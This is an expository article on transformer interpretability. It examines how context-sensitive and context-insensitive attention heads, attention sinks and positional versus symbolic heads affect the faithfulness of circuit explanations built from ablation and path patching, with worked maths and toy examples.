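# Context-sensitive and context-insensitive attention heads, and the faithfulness of explanations based on ablation

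## Attention heads, circuits and ablation

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every position in the text it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to that vector. Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. At each position, a head reads from that position and the ones before it, and adds what it reads to the vector there. Some heads read from different positions depending on the prompt's content. Others read from the same relative position, such as the previous token, in almost any text. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, call the first kind context-sensitive and the second context-insensitive.

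The distinction matters for interpretability research, which tries to explain what a model does in terms of its parts. Researchers identify a circuit, a small set of components that seem to carry out some task. They test it by ablation, overwriting the outputs of heads with something uninformative and measuring how far performance falls. If this test doesn't detect a head's effect, researchers leave the head out of the explanation, regardless of what it was doing in the model.

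### What a head computes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote the output of a head in a form that separates where it reads from what it copies. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, V x_j .$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. For each $i$, the weights are positive and sum to 1. The matrix $A$ of all these weights is the head's attention pattern. The matrix $V$ ($W_O W_V$ in the paper's notation) is learned in training and is the same for every prompt. The sum $h_i$ is the head's output at position $i$.

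To get the weights, the head computes a query from $x_i$ and a key from each $x_j$, takes the dot product of the query with every key, and applies a softmax, which turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head attends to, and the values $V x_j$ determine what it copies from them. To illustrate this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In their simplified models, which have only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

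A head's output can therefore change while its attention pattern stays the same. For example, a head that puts all its weight on the preceding position has $A_{i,i-1} = 1$ and output $V x_{i-1}$. It always reads from the same relative position, but its output after "John" differs from its output after "Alex".

### Previous-token heads and induction heads

A head that attends only to the previous token is a previous-token head. Real ones fit this description approximately. In a two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, one first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back.

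*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output raises the score of the token it attends to. Given [A][B] ... [A], it makes [B] more likely to come next, whatever A and B are.

Induction takes two heads in different layers. At [B], a previous-token head copies information about [A] into the vector there. Later, at the second [A], the induction head forms a query from [A] and compares it with the keys of all earlier positions. The key at [B] matches because it contains the copied information about [A], so the induction head reads from [B] and copies it. Without the previous-token head, the key at [B] would contain no information about [A] and would not match. Consistent with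 this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but not in models with one. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

### A circuit for one task

The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification. In this task, the model should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought a drink for" with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They used 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects.

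They scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task, partly because they can check new results against the old circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives this as one reason for choosing the task.

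Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Each label below gives a head's layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", they copy information about the "John" just before it. |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", they read from the first and signal the repetition. |
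| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", they read from "and", and their output also signals the repetition. |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, they read from the second "John" and lower the name movers' attention to both "John"s. |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, they read mainly from "Mary" and copy the name to the output. |
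| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | They do the reverse of the name movers and push down the score of the name they read. |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | They take over the copying when the regular name movers are out of action. |

In this circuit, the induction heads' output signals the position of the first "John". Ordinary induction would instead raise the score of "and", the word that followed the first "John", which would not help with the task. To measure how much the position signal matters, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered prompts, in which the position of the first "John", the name itself, or both had changed. The resulting logit difference was close to $2.31P + 0.99T$. Here $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one; $T$ works the same way for the name,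 with 0 for a random name. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as the name. Part of the position signal comes through the induction heads, which attend to "and" only because a previous-token head has copied information about "John" there. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads encode a position.

### Comparing two prompts

The search for such heads starts from a pair of prompts. The clean prompt contains the information the task needs, and the corrupted prompt matches it except that this information is missing. Andersen and colleagues' printed example pairs the sentence above with "When John and Mary went to the store, Alex bought a drink for". Neither John nor Mary occurs twice in this prompt, and nothing in it favours one over the other. In the dataset they used for their experiments, however, all three names change, as they do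 in the corrupted prompts of Wang and colleagues. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) instead puts "Mary" in the second clause, which makes "John" the right answer.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros (zero ablation), with its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation), or with its value on another prompt (resample ablation). These methods do not all remove the same information. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation. They averaged over prompts with three different names so that the average would carry no information about a repeated name.

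An ablated head affects everything downstream of it, which leaves open whether it acts on the output directly or by way of other heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for this purpose, changes only what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver):

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again with all heads frozen at their clean outputs, except the sender, which gets its corrupted output. Record what now reaches the receiver.
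3. Run the clean prompt once more, feed the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

A large drop means that the route matters. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the network. With the logits as receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. With the name movers' queries as receiver, they found the S-inhibition heads, and with the S-inhibition heads' values as receiver, they found duplicate-token and induction heads. Finally, they used the induction heads' keys at "and" as receiver and found the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. They also looked for a second known way of building an induction head, which works through its queries, and found no significant effect.

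*The Same But Different* (2024) describes path patching as the most standard and widely accepted technique in the field. Coarser patching finds fewer of the relevant heads. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean output of one whole head at a time in a corrupted run and measured the effect by logit difference, they detected only one of the three name mover heads.

The direction of the replacement also matters. Putting corrupted values into a clean run shows which components the behaviour needs, while putting clean values into a corrupted run shows which are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, corrupting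 the head's output breaks the completion, but restoring that output alone doesn't bring it back, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only tried restoring would wrongly conclude that the head plays no part.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a circuit. Here $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference after ablating every head outside $C$.

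A circuit $C$ is faithful to the model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the circuit of 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's score, $F(M) = 3.56$.

A faithful explanation can still be incomplete, because a model may do the same job twice. If two identical sub-circuits run in parallel and either one suffices, an explanation that names only one is faithful but omits half of what happens. GPT-2 small comes close to this case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup name mover heads compensated. The logit difference of a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers and some of the early heads, was only 0.1 away from the full model's.

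Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to score similarly when the same heads are removed from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to check them all. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search for large gaps found some of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. The paper lists four of the sets that produced such gaps, and each contains at least one previous-token head. However, the sets mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit lacks.

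Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute to its score. For every head $v$ in $C$, there must be some set $K$ of other heads in $C$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Removing $K$ first keeps redundant heads from masking the effect of $v$. For example, the intact circuit scores about 3.1. Removing the previous-token head 2.2 lowers the score to 2.28, and also removing 4.11, another previous-token head, lowers it to 1.31. Every head in the circuit passed this test, though for some the change was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

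### Heads that behave alike on both prompts

Patching traces only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between the two finds the components that deal with the person, but misses any that would work identically for both, such as those that determine that the answer should be a country.

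Previous-token heads are a harder case, because their attention pattern is the same on both prompts but their output may or may not be. Wang and colleagues found heads 2.2 and 4.11 because their corrupted prompts changed every name, which also changed the vector these heads wrote at "and". In the printed pair, only the second "John" becomes "Alex", so the two prompts are identical up to the comma. Since a head reads only from the current and earlier positions, every head in the model writes the same vector at "and" in both runs, and exchanging one for the other has no effect. On that pair the previous-token heads would score zero for what they write at "and", although the circuit loses more than half its logit difference without them. The general problem is what a researcher can conclude about heads that behave alike on both prompts when the method ranks heads by comparing the two.

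## What it means for a head to depend on its context

A head's behavior can be the same on two prompts in several ways. The head may attend to the same positions, write the same vector, or matter equally to the model's answer. The published definitions of context-sensitive and context-insensitive heads do not specify which of these must stay the same, and a comparison of two prompts will miss different heads depending on which one is used.

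### The 2025 definitions

In an appendix to their paper, Andersen and colleagues call a head context-insensitive if it has the same "activation pattern" whatever the input, and give the previous-token head as an example. A context-sensitive head has a distinct pattern only when the text contains a particular arrangement of tokens. Their example is the induction head, which needs a repeated token. They add that a context-sensitive head should be inactive on corrupted prompts, because these lack the arrangement.

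The paper also defines task-critical heads, the heads that a model needs to solve a task and that a circuit for the task should therefore include. Many task-critical heads are context-sensitive, but the paper names previous-token heads as an exception. A researcher can tell whether a head is context-sensitive just by observing it on different prompts, but testing whether it is task-critical takes an intervention, because the definition depends on what happens to the task without the head.

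The wording of these definitions shifts between two meanings of "activation". In the appendix, "activation pattern" must refer to the attention pattern, since the paper describes both examples by where the heads attend. In the main text, however, Andersen and colleagues write that context-sensitive heads "produce different activations across clean and corrupted data", while context-insensitive heads "remain constant". An activation is usually any number or vector that a network computes on a given input, including a head's output. With that meaning, the claim about context-insensitive heads is false for their own example, since a previous-token head's output changes with the preceding word.

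The slip affects their argument. They reason that context-insensitive heads have nearly identical attention patterns on the two prompts, so a pruning method that compares activations on those prompts will give these heads negligible scores. This follows only if the vectors are nearly identical too.

"Inactive" is also ambiguous. An induction head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head still attends to something when there is no match. It is then inactive only in the sense that its output is very small.

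### Pattern, output and effect

A head is best called context-insensitive if its attention pattern stays about the same across prompts, and constant-output if its output stays about the same. A head's effect on the answer is a third property, which can be defined for a given prompt as the change in the logit difference from ablating the head. The pattern, the output and the effect can each stay fixed across prompts while the other two change.

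The previous-token head has a fixed attention pattern but a changing output. A head's pattern can also change while its output stays the same, for example when attention moves from one position to another with the same value vector.

A head that always produces the same output can still have different effects on different prompts, because later components may use that output differently. Suppose a head writes the same vector on every prompt, and a later neuron responds only when that vector occurs together with a sign that the text is French. Ablating the head would then change the model's answers only on French text. Conversely, a head's output can vary across prompts while its effect on the answer stays the same, if no later component responds to the variation.

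### Splitting the change in output

How much of a change in output comes from the pattern? There is an exact answer for any pair of prompts of the same length. Let $A_c$ and $A_r$ be a head's attention patterns on the clean and the corrupted prompt. Let $V_c$ and $V_r$ be the matrices whose rows are the value vectors $Vx_j$ on each prompt. The head's outputs at all positions are then the rows of $A_cV_c$ and $A_rV_r$. Adding and subtracting $A_rV_c$ gives

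$$A_cV_c - A_rV_r = A_r(V_c - V_r) + (A_c - A_r)V_c .$$

The first term on the right is the change in what the head reads, with its attention pattern held as it was on the corrupted prompt. The second term is the change in where the head reads from. If the pattern is fixed, $A_c - A_r$ is zero, which removes the second term but does not affect the first.

The first term can be larger than one would expect from the tokens alone. A value vector depends on $x_j$, which contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position. For example, if only the first "John" is changed to "Alex" in the indirect-object task's sentence about John and Mary, the token before "bought" is still "John". In the original sentence, the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 have added a signal at that position indicating that the name has occurred before. The previous-token head 4.11 reads from this position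 in the next layer, so its output at "bought" can differ between the two prompts even though its pattern and the token it reads are the same.

The second term can be zero even when the pattern changes. Each row of $A_c$ and of $A_r$ sums to 1, so each row of their difference sums to 0. If the value vectors are equal at all the positions that gain or lose attention, the gains and losses cancel. The head is then context-sensitive but has a constant output.

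The split is exact but not unique. Adding and subtracting $A_cV_r$ instead gives $A_c(V_c - V_r) + (A_c - A_r)V_r$. The two splits differ in which term includes $(A_c - A_r)(V_c - V_r)$, the part of the change that requires both a new pattern and new content. For a context-insensitive head this part is zero, so the two splits are the same. For other heads, a claim such as "most of the change comes from the pattern" may be true of one split and false of the other.

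### Three toy heads

A small example shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose the clean prompt is "run Mary run" and the corrupted prompt is "run Alex fast", with one token per word. Three heads write to the last position, and each head's output has two coordinates. The first coordinate raises the score of "Mary" as the next word, and the second raises the score of "Alex".

The previous-token head puts 0.9 of its attention on the name and the remaining 0.1 on the first word. For this head, "Mary" has the value vector (1, 0), "Alex" has (0, 1), and "run" has (0, 0). Its output is therefore (0.9, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 0.9) on the corrupted one.

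The induction head has the same value vectors. On the clean prompt, the last word has occurred before and "Mary" came after it, so the head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.2 on the first word. It therefore writes (0.8, 0). On the corrupted prompt, "fast" has not occurred before, so the head puts all its attention on the first word and writes (0, 0).

The third head always attends to the first word, which is "run" on both prompts. Its value vector for "run" is (0.5, 0), so it writes (0.5, 0) both times.

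| Head | Clean output | Corrupted output | Change from content, $A_r(V_c - V_r)$ | Change from pattern, $(A_c - A_r)V_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | (0.9, −0.9) | (0, 0) |
| Induction head | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| First-token head | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first-token and previous-token heads are both context-insensitive, but only the first-token head is a constant-output head. The previous-token head's output changes more than the induction head's: the change has a length of about 1.27, compared with 0.8. A researcher who compared attention patterns would therefore find only the induction head, while one who compared outputs would rank the previous-token head first.

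The induction head also shows that the split is ambiguous. In the table, the pattern accounts for its whole change, (0.8, 0). In the other version, content accounts for (0.8, −0.8) and the pattern for (0, 0.8), which add up to the same change.

Neither comparison detects the first-token head, although it raises the score of "Mary" by 0.5 on both prompts. A head can therefore contribute to the score even when its output is constant.

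### Attention sinks and dormant heads

Real models have heads that resemble the first-token head. Many heads in large language models put most of their attention on the first token of the text, even when that token has little to do with what follows. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Punctuation marks can be sinks too. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) used the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." to track the heads in one layer of OLMo, an open language model, during its training. The average share of attention on the first token and the period rose quickly and then stayed between 0.9 and 1.

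A head that attends to the first token should have a steady output. Heads never attend to later positions, so the vector at the first position depends only on the first token, in every layer. If all the prompts start with the same token, the head's value vector $v_1$ at that position is identical across them.

The rest of the head's attention can still make its output vary, but only by a limited amount. Suppose the head always puts at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of its attention on the first token, and every other value vector is within $D$ of $v_1$. Then its output is always within $\varepsilon D$ of $v_1$, so its outputs on any two prompts differ by at most $2\varepsilon D$.

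The usual explanation for why training produces heads that attend to an uninformative token is that this lets a head do nothing. Guo and colleagues found that sink tokens have much smaller value vectors than other tokens, so a head that attends to them adds little. They call a head active at a token if it contributes substantially there, and dormant if it contributes very little.

They reproduced this behaviour in a small model. Its training text began with a start marker, and each character was usually drawn from fixed probabilities that depended on the character before it. But after three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. The model was a one-layer transformer with a single attention head. Its feed-forward part learned the fixed probabilities, and the head learned to do the copying. The head attended to the preceding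 character at a trigger and to the start marker everywhere else. The start marker had the smallest value vector in the text.

Their analysis of training describes a feedback loop. When the head's contribution would only make predictions worse, training moves its attention to a token with a small value vector, and more attention on that token shrinks its value vector further. When they replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, the small model learned the task without forming a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) similarly proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve another task in which a head must act only after a trigger. A model with the alternative function solves that task perfectly without a sink.

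The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers have confirmed small value vectors at sinks in the language models BERT, LLaMA and OLMo and in vision transformers, which process images. Why these vectors shrink is still unclear, according to the survey.

### How constant the output really is

A dormant head's output is roughly constant because the head writes almost nothing. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found evidence that the sink can also supply a constant that isn't zero. They divided the output of the attention layers in Llama 2 7B, Meta's language model, into the part from sink tokens and the part from all others. The sinks' part was nearly identical at every position of a prompt and very similar across prompts. Sun and colleagues compare it to a bias, a fixed number that a network adds regardless of its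 input.

In this model the sinks are the first token and the first period or line break. Sun and colleagues found that at both kinds of sink, two entries of the vector are enormous. In one case the largest was above 2,000 in magnitude, while the median was about 0.2. Before a head reads a vector, the model rescales it to a standard size. At a sink, this shrinks all but the two large entries almost to zero, so the head gets almost no information about the words before a period or line break.

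The enormous entries are close to constant. Over 100 long texts, the largest had a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141.0, about 5.5% of the mean. In the larger Llama 2 13B, the corresponding figure was 1.1%. To test whether the remaining variation mattered, Sun and colleagues fixed the entries at their means in the layer where they first appear. The 7B model's average accuracy on five benchmarks went from 68.95% to 68.94%. Setting the same few entries to zero lowered it to 36.75%. The model depends heavily on these values, although they contain almost no information about the prompt.

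This is good evidence that the sinks' contribution is constant, but not that any head's whole output is. The part that comes from other tokens still varies with the text, and small value vectors at the sink make that part a larger share of the output. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on a sink whose value vector is 5% as long as those of other tokens. If the other tokens' value vectors have length 1, the sink contributes a vector of length 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and the other 5% of the attention can contribute one of length up to 0.05. The head's output is small, but up to about half of it may change from prompt to prompt.

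An attention pattern that looks like a sink doesn't guarantee a small output. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways of picking inactive heads on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They set the chosen heads' outputs to zero and measured the models' accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. When they chose heads by the share of attention on the first token, they could switch off 4.6% of heads on average before accuracy fell by more than 1%. With the best other measure for each model, most often the average size of the head's output, they could switch off 12.2%. For one version of OLMo 2, the figures were 1.5% and 19.5%.

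Attention patterns alone can mislead in both directions. Some heads that attend to the first token write something the model depends on, and some heads with unremarkable patterns write almost nothing. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads separately for each input, so the 12.2% is the average share of heads that a model can do without on a given question. Those heads may differ from question to question, and the share that is dormant on every question could be much lower.

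There is also a kind of sink whose output is the same across positions but not across inputs. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish heads that use a sink to do nothing from heads that use it to broadcast, which means writing the same substantial vector at many positions. They prove that a sink of the first type must have a small value vector. If the sink receives at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and the longest value vector has length $V_{\max}$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

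$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon} .$$

If a head puts at least 95% of its attention on the sink and its output is exactly zero, the sink's value vector can be at most about 5% as long as the longest value vector. So if the sink's value vector has an ordinary length, the head's output must be nonzero.

Fesser and colleagues found both do-nothing and broadcasting sinks in DINOv2, a vision transformer. The sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while some in the deeper layers had vectors of ordinary length. Setting the sink's value to zero made little difference to the model's later representations for do-nothing sinks but a clear difference for broadcasting sinks, which supported the distinction. In a small model they trained to copy one token's content to every position, the broadcast vector changed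 with the input because it was a transformed copy of that token. Someone who saw only the attention pattern, or only that the head wrote the same thing everywhere in a prompt, could easily mistake such a head for a constant-output head.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. In a vision transformer, any token can collect information from the whole image and pass it on. The first token of a text can't do this because it receives no information from the tokens after it. A later sink, such as a period, could in principle pass on information about the words before it. The results of Sun and colleagues are evidence against this in Llama 2 7B, but they don't rule it out for other models.

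### Sensitive with respect to which prompts?

Andersen and colleagues define a context-insensitive head by its behaviour on any input. Experiments can't establish this, because a head whose pattern stays fixed on a thousand prompts might still change on the next one. Showing that a head's pattern does change can take only two prompts. In practice, a head is context-insensitive on some set of prompts. A head that is insensitive on one set is also insensitive on every subset, so testing on a narrower set can make more heads look insensitive.

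Every head computes its attention pattern anew for each input, from vectors that contain information about words as well as positions, so the architecture does not make any head insensitive to context. A previous-token head keeps the same pattern across texts only to the extent that its queries and keys depend on position and not on the words, and unusual text may disrupt this.

Even an induction head can look context-insensitive, depending on the choice of prompts. If the second toy prompt had been "run Alex run", the last word would have occurred before on both prompts. The induction head would have put 0.8 of its attention on the name each time and written (0.8, 0) and then (0, 0.8). Its pattern would be fixed and its output would change, as with the previous-token head. It counts as context-sensitive only because the original corrupted prompt has no repeated word. The result for the first-token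 head also depends on the prompts. Its output stays the same because both prompts start with "run", and it might change if one started with "walk" instead.

The same thing happens in full-sized models. Guo and colleagues describe a head in Llama 2 7B (layer 16, head 25) that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code from GitHub. On Wikipedia text, it attends to the first token, and setting its output to zero hardly affects the model's predictions. On code, its attention spreads to other tokens, and zeroing its output makes predictions significantly worse. A researcher who tested the head only on Wikipedia articles would classify it as having constant output and little effect. Guo and colleagues report that many other heads also switch with the type of text, though often under conditions that are harder to describe.

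The heads that attend most to the first token can differ even between ordinary benchmarks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took one OLMo 2 model and, on each of several benchmarks, marked the 15% of heads with the most attention on the first token. On MMLU, these heads were concentrated in the later layers and made up more than 60% of layer 23. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, many were in early layers, including more than half of layer 3. The cut-off for the top 15% was 7.7% of a head's attention on MMLU and 26.5% on PIQA. When they marked heads by the size of their outputs instead, the share of marked heads in each layer stayed much the same across benchmarks.

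## How context dependence is measured

Most methods measure a head's attention pattern or its output, but not both. Some researchers move parts of a prompt to see whether a head's attention follows the content. Others replace attention patterns with fixed averages, sort heads by the positions they attend to, or compute how much a head's output varies between prompts.

### Place or content

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) asked whether a head's attention to a token depends on where the token is or on what it is. Their definitions use the scores a head computes before the softmax. For a query at the last position of a prompt, let $a_{kj}$ be the score the head would give to the vector $x_k$ if it were at position $j$. In the actual prompt, each $x_k$ is at position $k$, so the scores are $a_{11}$, $a_{22}$ and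 so on.

The head acts positionally on this prompt if the score depends only on the position, so that $a_{kj} = a_{jj}$ for all earlier positions $j$ and $k$. Rearranging the earlier vectors then leaves the score at each position unchanged. A perfect previous-token head is positional. The head acts symbolically if the score depends only on the vector, so that $a_{kj} = a_{kk}$ and each vector keeps its score when it is moved. An example is a head that attends to the word "Mary" wherever it occurs.

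If a head meets both conditions exactly, all the $a_{kj}$ are equal and every earlier position gets the same weight. Urrutia and colleagues prove that something similar holds approximately. Let $P$ be the average of $(a_{kj} - a_{jj})^2$ over all pairs of earlier positions, which measures how far the head is from positional, and let $S$ be the average of $(a_{kj} - a_{kk})^2$, which measures how far it is from symbolic. Then the variance of the actual scores satisfies

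$$\mathrm{Var}(a_{jj}) \le P + S .$$

The proof is short. If $j$ and $k$ are independent random positions, the variance is half the average of $(a_{jj} - a_{kk})^2$. This difference splits into two steps:

$$a_{jj} - a_{kk} = (a_{jj} - a_{kj}) + (a_{kj} - a_{kk}) .$$

Since $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$, the average squared difference is at most $2P + 2S$. The variance of the scores is half that average, so it is at most $P + S$. For example, if $P$ and $S$ are both 0.01, the scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.14. Two positions whose scores are that far apart differ in attention weight by a factor of only about 1.15.

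The theorem covers only the positions before the query. A head that attends almost entirely to the query's own position, and gives tiny, equal weights to all the earlier ones, would therefore count as both positional and symbolic.

A positional head can still be context-sensitive, because the definition of "positional" holds the query fixed. Urrutia and colleagues show this with a task in which the last token is a number and the answer is the token at that position. They prove that a purely positional head can solve the task and that a purely symbolic one can't. The positional head attends to a different position whenever the number changes, so its attention pattern depends on the prompt. Conversely, a head that attends to a start marker because of the marker's content is symbolic, but its pattern is the same on every prompt that begins with the marker.

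Some tasks require information about both content and position. For example, if a symbol occurs several times and the model has to retrieve whatever accompanied its latest occurrence, it needs content to find the occurrences and position to identify the latest one. In the simplified one-layer model of Urrutia and colleagues, a head that solves this task is neither purely positional nor purely symbolic.

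### Swapping lines of text

To score real heads, Urrutia and colleagues gave language models a list of 256 people and the colours they like, one person per line, followed by a question about one of them. They picked nine evenly spaced lines and swapped them in pairs. Let $(d_i, d_j)$ be the average attention from the last token to lines $i$ and $j$ before a swap, and $(d_i', d_j')$ the average attention to the same two places after it. The positional score for that swap is the cosine similarity between $(d_i', d_j')$ and $(d_i, d_j)$. The symbolic score is the cosine similarity between $(d_i', d_j')$ and the reversed pair, $(d_j, d_i)$. A head's overall scores are averages over the swaps, with more weight on swaps of lines that initially received very different amounts of attention.

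For example, suppose a head gives one line an attention weight of 0.30 and another 0.02. If the weights stay in place after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is about 0.13. If the weights move with the text, the scores are reversed. If the head instead gives each line 0.16 after the swap, both scores are about 0.75. A head that mixes the two behaviours can therefore score fairly high on both, even when its attention on the original prompt is not close to uniform.

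In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers of eight heads, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores and heads in late layers high symbolic scores. Heads that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other. The scores also depended on which line of the list the question was about. Symbolic behaviour was dominant for the first line and gradually became less dominant for lines nearer the end.

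The scores have two further limitations. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so a head that puts 99% of its attention on the first token of the prompt is scored on how the remaining 1% is distributed, and a nearly dormant head can look strongly symbolic. The experiment also departs from the definition, in which only the vectors at the earlier positions move and the query stays the same. Swapping lines of text requires rerunning the whole model, and the earlier layers may produce different vectors at every position after the swap, including the last one. A change in a late head's attention may therefore originate in another head.

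Urrutia and colleagues traced the two behaviours to how these models represent position. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on the distance between them. Pairs that rotate quickly can distinguish neighbouring positions, while those that rotate slowly hardly change over a long stretch of text, so their contribution depends mostly on content.

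When Urrutia and colleagues scored each rotation frequency separately, the low ones behaved symbolically and moderately high ones positionally. At the highest frequencies, some heads had high scores of both kinds and nearly uniform attention, as the theorem requires. The researchers also trained one-layer models with a single head and a single frequency. Low-frequency models did badly at finding a token by its position, and high-frequency models did badly at finding it by its content. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone because the researchers set the frequency themselves.

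### Training and longer sequences

In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) examined when the two behaviours appear during training. They trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two puzzles. In the number puzzle, a sequence consists of letters followed by numbers. The model must start at the last number, jump back that many positions, and repeat this with each number it lands on until it reaches a letter. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair of symbols, and the second symbol identifies the earlier pair to jump to. Both puzzles take one to four jumps.

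At the start of training, the heads had high positional and symbolic scores because random weights produce nearly uniform attention. Accuracy reached its maximum around the time the heads became clearly positional or symbolic. The model for the letter puzzle used only symbolic heads. The model for the number puzzle used positional heads for the jumps and symbolic heads to carry the answer through the remaining layers. This model learned to make one jump first, then two, three and four, as more positional heads formed. The timing suggests that the models need these heads, but some other change during training could also explain both the scores and the accuracy.

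The models differed most on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the 17-token puzzles by adding irrelevant tokens at the start. Accuracy on the letter puzzle stayed above 90% up to a length of 850 tokens, whereas the model for the number puzzle barely generalized to longer sequences.

They explain this by the gap between a head's highest score and its second highest. Consider a positional head with a single frequency $\theta$ that is supposed to read from a given distance. Its score is the cosine of $\theta$ times the error in distance, so it is 1 at the right position and close to 1 wherever the rotation has come almost full circle. For a sequence of length $n$, the gap is at most

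$$\min\left\{1 - \cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}.$$

At $n = 100$, that is less than 0.002. A previous-token head built the same way would have the same problem, since it is the special case where the distance is always 1. Real heads combine many frequencies, so a wrong position would get a nearly equal score only if it were almost a whole number of turns from the correct one at every frequency. The bound therefore explains how a positional head could fail on long text but doesn't show that previous-token heads in language models do. For a symbolic head, the corresponding bound doesn't approach zero if the rotation is slow enough.

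Urrutia and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with their reasoning modes off, on one-jump versions of the puzzles. At length 100, all three scored below 10% on the number version and above 65% on the letter version. This agrees with the prediction, but the researchers observed only the models' answers, and the gap in scores may have causes unrelated to positional heads.

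### Freezing the attention pattern

A more direct test of whether a model needs its attention patterns to vary with the input is to hold them fixed. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, averaged each head's attention pattern over many texts and used the average for every input. Freezing the pattern removes the term $(A_c - A_r)V_c$ from the split of a head's output introduced earlier and keeps the term that comes from content.

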